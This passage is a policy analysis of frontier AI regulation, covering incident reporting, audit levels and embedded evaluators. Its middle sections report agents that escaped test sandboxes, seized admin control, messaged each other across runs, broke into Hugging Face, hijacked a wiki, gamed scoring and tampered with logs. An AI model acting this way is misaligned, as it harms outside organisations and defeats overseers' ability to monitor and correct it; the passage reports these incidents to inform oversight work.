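The city also enforced the law poorly. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of enforcement by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

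The comptroller's office said in an announcement on the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The documents the law requires were supposed to show officials where to look, but the employers most worth inspecting may have produced none. The gap between 17 and one suggests that better checking would still have caught more. The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

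Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. There are few developers, officials know who they are, and computing power or revenue mostly determines whether a law covers them. A missing training summary for a recent model is therefore much stronger evidence of a breach than a missing notice in New York City. But the absence of an incident report from a developer is as hard to interpret as the absence of a notice from an employer.

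### Who noticed the break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks and signed the EU's Code of Practice before the incidents of July 2026 became public. These commitments did not prevent either company's models from leaving their test environments. The companies' later disclosures show in some detail who noticed the incidents and when.

According to its technical report, OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on an internal software service and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test of hacking ability, and the staff on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and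 resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

OpenAI's agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, which it announced on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, when it found stolen login details that Hugging Face had already replaced. It told the public on 21 July.

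That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious one, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

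In a separate incident that became public in September, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company said anything.

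| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | German wiki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who exposed it | Hugging Face | Anthropic, from its own records | Outside researchers |
| When the developer recognised it | A week after the attack ended | Up to about three months after the first incident | Weeks before it confirmed the incident |
| What led to public disclosure | Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's investigation | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | The researchers' findings |
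| Known role of a legal reporting duty in the discovery | None | None | None |

### What the documents had foreseen

The companies had foreseen the general danger. OpenAI had treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework five months before the attack. It also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a test environment designed to prevent uncontrolled network activity. An official checking whether OpenAI had identified the risk of cyberattacks would have found that it had.

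But OpenAI had not planned well for agents that cooperated across separate test runs, or for a security problem that was also a sign of a misbehaving model. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit existing incident categories. It is adding to the plan a protocol that specifies which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

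One of the new rules shows how a written procedure could matter. OpenAI's systems page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, the staff on call had to decide for themselves whether a strange alert justified stopping a test. If this rule had applied and the system had rated the alert as most severe, they would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

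This is an argument for better paperwork, but it doesn't show that the law would have produced it. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and a plan much vaguer than the detailed one OpenAI wrote after the attack could satisfy that requirement.

The company also says that its current monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after the attack, when it knew exactly what it wanted to catch. Before July, it had used this kind of monitoring mainly for its staff's coding work and much less for research. The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. OpenAI therefore used the monitoring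 least in a setting where its models had some of the fewest restrictions.

Anthropic's failure was simpler. It told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it used, had left the connection open. Homewood and colleagues' four tiers of evidence fit this case well. A reviewer who read the instructions would have found the right safeguard described there, but trying to load a web page from the test machine would have shown that it didn't exist. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner by checking all routes to the internet beforehand or by monitoring the logs during the tests.

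Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view has some merit, since the models had been told to break into a target and had wrong information about where they were. But one model continued after it recognised that the system was real, so running the tests better would not have removed the whole problem.

The OpenAI case also raises doubts about the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary post with the same title that the agents spent days on ways to make the test's scoring system accept cheating and also tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the models discussed such deception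 openly in their written reasoning, which helped investigators spot it. A log could be much less useful to a regulator if a model kept its intentions out of its written reasoning.

OpenAI limited what these investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as 7 to 13 July, although the San Francisco news site Mission Local says it began on 26 June. Neither period includes the warnings in May. Mission Local also reports that the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account, and on what California can prove in court, to learn who at OpenAI knew what.

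### What the reporting duties added

They seem to have added nothing in California. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

It is less clear whether he was right. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers, which New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define identically. Three require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur here, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply.

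The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's wording than KQED's, which reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The reports published on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke, describe attempts to tamper with logs. This makes the case for a reportable incident stronger than it was when he spoke, although OpenAI could still dispute that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law also requires.

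A report might not have told officials much anyway. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. The public would not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The exemption also covers the summaries developers must send the state about risks from models they use internally, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the danger beforehand. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

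The EU asks for much more. Signatories of the Code must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, and include the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and a root-cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch the press, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models. If OpenAI had been required to provide a root-cause analysis of the events of 5 July, somebody might have had to ask what the agents were writing to each other.

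The duty to report may not have applied, because the AI Act may not cover a model that is still in testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the duty is also tied to market access. The Commission takes a broader view. Both companies filed reports, but the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been. In the wiki case, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take.

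These reports may still lead to formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open them against both companies within weeks.

### Did the paperwork fail?

Both companies had frameworks, plans and signed commitments, and their models still broke into other organisations' systems. This could be read as a failure of paper compliance, but it doesn't show that the documents were useless, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them. The stronger evidence for that reading is that OpenAI had alerts, responders and a response plan, and still restarted its tests a day before agents got back onto the internet.

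For legal duties, the timeline mostly contradicts the other reading, which is that disclosure duties worked because they made the failures visible. Hugging Face announced first, OpenAI followed, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records. KQED found no law in force that required public disclosure of such incidents. OpenAI would also have found it hard to stay silent, since Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Anthropic could have stayed silent more easily, because the organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, but it disclosed them anyway. Fear of later exposure or of a regulator may have influenced that decision, but there is no public evidence either way.

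The second reading is more convincing if it is about records rather than reports. Anthropic could search its past test runs within days only because it had kept the transcripts. But those transcripts had contained evidence of a break-in since April, and nobody had looked for it. A duty to keep records would have made no difference here unless someone also had a duty, or at least a reason, to read them.

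The incidents also repeat the problem from New York City. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had none. By October, according to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen was also citing losses of control at Google DeepMind and Meta. A regulator that had counted disclosures in July would have ranked OpenAI and Anthropic as the most dangerous because they had looked hardest for failures or been caught.

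Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a security failure, even if nobody gets hurt. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a developer doesn't suffer for searching thoroughly. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to tell officials about its agents' messages in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the team that saw the messages would first have had to recognise them as worth reporting, and the people in charge of incident response still hadn't done so in early July.

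## Can outside auditors and embedded evaluators do what regulators cannot?

An outsider assigned to read Anthropic's test logs might have found its models' break-ins sooner, and some governments and developers now want outsiders to do this kind of work. Outsiders could bring skills that a regulator lacks and see records that a developer would never publish, or they could just produce more paperwork. Their usefulness depends on whether anyone has to examine the model and whether the findings reach somebody who can act on them.

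### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit of a frontier developer with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence the audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can find | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one model through an API, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Most of what the company says about itself | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
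| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the models' internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews, for months | That the parts nobody sampled resemble the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, any process or decision, and all relevant staff, for several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
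| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, continuously | That well-studied encryption holds, and that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Larkfield reported only the middle score from its five test runs, omitting one that crossed its limit. An AAL-1 auditor might run its own exercises and never learn of the other four runs. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of Larkfield's tests and read samples of the logs, so it would have a fair chance of finding the run that crossed the limit.

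An auditor who checks only a sample of updates can still miss lapses. Suppose Larkfield updated its model 200 times last year and skipped the promised exercises after four of them. An auditor who checks 20 updates at random has about a 65% chance of missing all four.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. In January 2026, they thought that with enough investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They intend AAL-4 for unusually demanding uses, such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping to an AI safety agreement.

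The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the safety of a model, so even an AAL-3 audit would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Where the law sets no limit, auditors would have only the other two standards, which come largely from the industry.

### What an Illinois auditor has to check

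Illinois is the only American state whose frontier AI law requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

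The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which largely repeats SB 53's duties on false statements, safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

The Act therefore requires the auditor to verify that a developer follows its own framework, but does not expressly require a test of the model. If Larkfield promised to repeat its exercises after every major update and skipped two, the auditor should report it. If Larkfield repeated them every time but always used the weak method of typing each exercise into a chat window, the auditor could find full compliance. The auditor also would not have to ask whether a limit of 100 exercises was sensible.

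The ban on false statements could lead an auditor to test the filter as part of a thorough check of Larkfield's 99% claim. But the Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" without mentioning the model, and they could probably comply by checking only how Larkfield arrived at the figure. The Act also requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier models, so whoever writes those standards will largely decide how thorough the audits are.

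The audit does not cover developers' duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Skadden describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the text limits it to Section 10, and the reporting duty is in Section 15. An auditor would still look at how the company identifies incidents, because the framework has to cover that, but would not have to check whether the state received the reports.

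This audit does not fit neatly on the scale Brundage and colleagues propose. It examines decisions and controls, much as an AAL-2 audit does, but lacks the model tests that even AAL-1 includes. An annual audit may also be out of date soon after it appears. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

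Illinois does connect the audit to a regulator. A developer that skips it faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The same maximums apply to a developer that violates its own framework, so an auditor who documents a material deviation gives the attorney general most of what a case requires. The case would still be about whether the developer kept its commitments, but the evidence would come from someone with access to the company.

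The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the audit report before sending a copy to the attorney general. The Act also allows redactions if officials ask for more. Yet it exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a subpoena.

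### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The final text of one, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI, but does not require developers to hire one. This is more modest than the "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI's safety risks that the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

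Legislators also narrowed what counts as an audit. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, an auditor would have verified whether an AI model itself complied with state law, or assessed it against an "advanced safety standard". The final law refers to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply. The change may matter less than it seems for catastrophic risk, because SB 53 sets no limit on a model's behaviour that an auditor could have checked. Auditing models against a safety standard would have been a bigger step than checking their compliance with state law.

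The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must report whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, and must describe what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. These disclosures let readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

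SB 813 could also give audits some weight in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge may therefore treat an audit as some evidence of care even if it covered only procedures. That would come close to the symbolic compliance that Edelman described, although California's wording stops an audit from settling the case.

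### From a White House pledge to evaluators in the building

On 29 September 2026, President Trump presented an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI) had signed. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording would let a company hire either someone who tests models or someone who reviews procedures. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could break its promise to hire one of them without breaking the law.

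Anthropic had already promised more earlier that month, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The EU's AI Office uses a similar idea in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, which defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents to assess systemic risks "over an extended period".

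Embedded evaluators could see models that the company never releases, read logs that a regulator would not know to request, and ask an engineer why a test had stopped. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in May. An outsider who had spoken to both that team and the people in charge of incident response might have seen the messages' significance sooner.

The six-day investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research was a short precursor. Longer projects began in the autumn:

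- Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the consultancy's AI business Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.
- Anthropic also gave METR employee-level access for a team of six people, as Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reported in October.
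- OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

The public knows more about Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI than about any other. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and researchers who can explain them.

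This examination of the models is deeper than any that a regulator is known to have made. It seems closest to what Brundage and colleagues call AAL-2. OpenAI chooses what the evaluators see, so they could still miss a problem in a model or training run that it didn't show them.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, but argued that the agreements fall short of the access Altman had pledged, because each evaluator receives only what its assessment needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. A limited first phase may be a sensible start, and Mowshowitz hopes it will lead to the full commitment. None of these autumn projects appears to have published a final report by early December.

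### What the EU is preparing

The AI Office plans to hold its online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Its list of questions shows how much remains open:

- **Access:** Should evaluators see training data, internal-only models, monitoring systems and incident records? Should they hear in advance about new training methods?
- **Duration:** Should they stay continuously, for a fixed term, or return periodically?
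- **Scope:** How can they widen an assessment that is under way, and who settles a dispute about it?
- **Publication:** What may they publish about their methods, their findings and the access that the company refused? On what grounds may a company redact or delay a report, and for how long?

The workshop's answers could acquire legal force indirectly, though the workshop itself will not create a legal duty. If experts and the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as part of the "state of the art" that the AI Act requires, a developer that relied on three weeks of API access would find it harder to show that it had done enough.

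The AI Office has made more progress on deciding who counts as a suitable outsider. In July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It would score evaluators on two things:

- **qualification:** knowledge of the subject, such as biology or hacking, and skill in evaluating systemic risks
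- **independence:** freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence

The experts were mostly positive about the proposal, which is not final, but they raised concerns and asked for clarification, including about how to score financial and managerial independence. With a score, the AI Office could decide how much to trust a developer's outside tests without repeating them, which would help an office with few specialists. But the score would rate the evaluator, and a highly rated evaluator with a week of shallow access could still produce a poor test.

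Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. If those teams worked for the Commission, they would report directly to a body that can fine a developer or order a model off the market, which no private arrangement does. The Commission can already demand the access that a developer's employees have, but only for an evaluation on one of the grounds in Article 92. A permanent team would probably need a new legal basis or the developer's consent. The American government might also object, as the dispute over AISI's access suggests. Unless the EU set its own limit, the team would still be judging a model against the developer's.

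### Licensing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, and every developer would have to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed.

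Suppose the government decided that no released model may raise an amateur attacker's success rate by more than five percentage points. One private regulator might test Larkfield's model every week with its own software, and another might station inspectors at the company. The government would not need to know in advance which method was better, as long as it could measure the increase in the attacker's success rate.

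That condition is hard to meet, because Larkfield could dispute both the measurement and its relevance to real attacks. If the government cannot measure the outcome, it cannot tell a good private regulator from a lenient one, and developers have a strong incentive to choose the lenient one. Clark's company would be one of those developers. Hadfield and Clark's design could spare officials from inventing the tests, but officials would still have to decide how safe a model must be and check whether it is.

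California's SB 813 partly resembles this design. The state will designate expert organisations, but it has not set an outcome for them to achieve, and developers do not have to use them.

| Scheme | Does anyone have to use it? | Must an outsider examine the model? | Who can act on the findings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | No express duty | The attorney general, after redactions |
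| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Courts may consider an audit |
| White House accord | No | Not clearly | The company |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Yes, where the agreement covers it | The company, and others if a report is public |
| EU teams inside laboratories (Hungary's proposal) | Not settled | Probably | The Commission, if the teams work for it |
| Licensed private regulators (Hadfield and Clark) | Yes | Depends on the outcome the government sets | The private regulator and the government |

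### Who pays the auditor?

In Illinois, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. An auditor that criticises Larkfield therefore still collects this year's fee, but auditors know that Larkfield can hire a different one next year.

The best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some readings.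 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The rechecks would be harder to copy for frontier models than the payment system, because a model has no single reading that somebody can recheck as easily.

Illinois could adopt part of this without a new source of money, because its Act already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. If legislators amended the Act, the state could collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditors itself. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also recommend a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies.

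The pledges show the same problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a mild report reflected good safety or Accenture's interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds. Anthropic would not be paying these evaluators, but they would still depend on it for access.

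### Are there enough people?

Money is probably a smaller constraint than the shortage of people to do the work. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that barely met Illinois's $500 million threshold. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that the largest AI companies have now turned to.

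"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag about METR's team. He pointed out that evaluators with employee-level access also get as many documents as an employee does, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic, for example, searched more than 140,000 test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Six people working 40 hours a week would need almost a year to read them all at five minutes each.

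They could use software to pick out suspicious runs instead of reading them all, as long as they checked that the software worked. They could also choose a few claims to examine closely, as Apollo Research is doing at OpenAI. Only five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so even a small profession could cover the most capable models. Krell would rather have the six than nobody, but he wants readers to treat their findings as pilot results.

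Legal definitions might increase the number of auditors faster than their expertise. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety specialists, so a large accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few. California treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules as meeting several of its requirements. Accountants know how to trace a decision through a company's records, which suits an audit of internal controls. Laws that define an audit as a check of controls may therefore attract people with that skill, but few who can find a hidden ability in a model.

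### Who decides what the public learns?

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors.

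Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it keeps a right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

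The fear is reasonable, since an embedded evaluator might learn a training method that would be very valuable to a rival. But another source told Reuters that the same information can be what a reader needs to judge the risk. If Larkfield trained its model to recognise the regulator's tests, the training method would be both a trade secret and the evaluator's finding.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI partly answer this question. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can say so.

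Enforcement would work better with two versions of each report, a redacted one for the public and a full one for a regulator bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar. The EU may already be able to do this, since the Commission could request an evaluator's unredacted report under Article 91. A developer that expected such a request might give its evaluators less access, so these requests would be most useful if the Commission also made access compulsory.

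### Evaluators who get too close

People who spend months inside a company may come to share its view of what is normal, or hope to work there. AB 1405 bars an individual auditor from seeking a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version also prohibited taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. The final law still bars people from auditing a company for 12 months after working for it on the matter under audit.

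The AI Office is considering waiting periods and rotation for embedded evaluators. Both have drawbacks in a field this small. Rotation replaces people just as they have learned how the company works, and a long waiting period could deter specialists who want to keep their career options open. Companies have also discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would protect secrets but further shrink the supply of evaluators. Two small teams with separate employers might be a safeguard with fewer drawbacks, since each would know that the other could expose a problem it missed.

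Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors. Whoever is right, engineers who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less. Illinois and California protect employees who report certain dangers to the authorities, but neither law clearly covers an informal conversation with a private evaluator.
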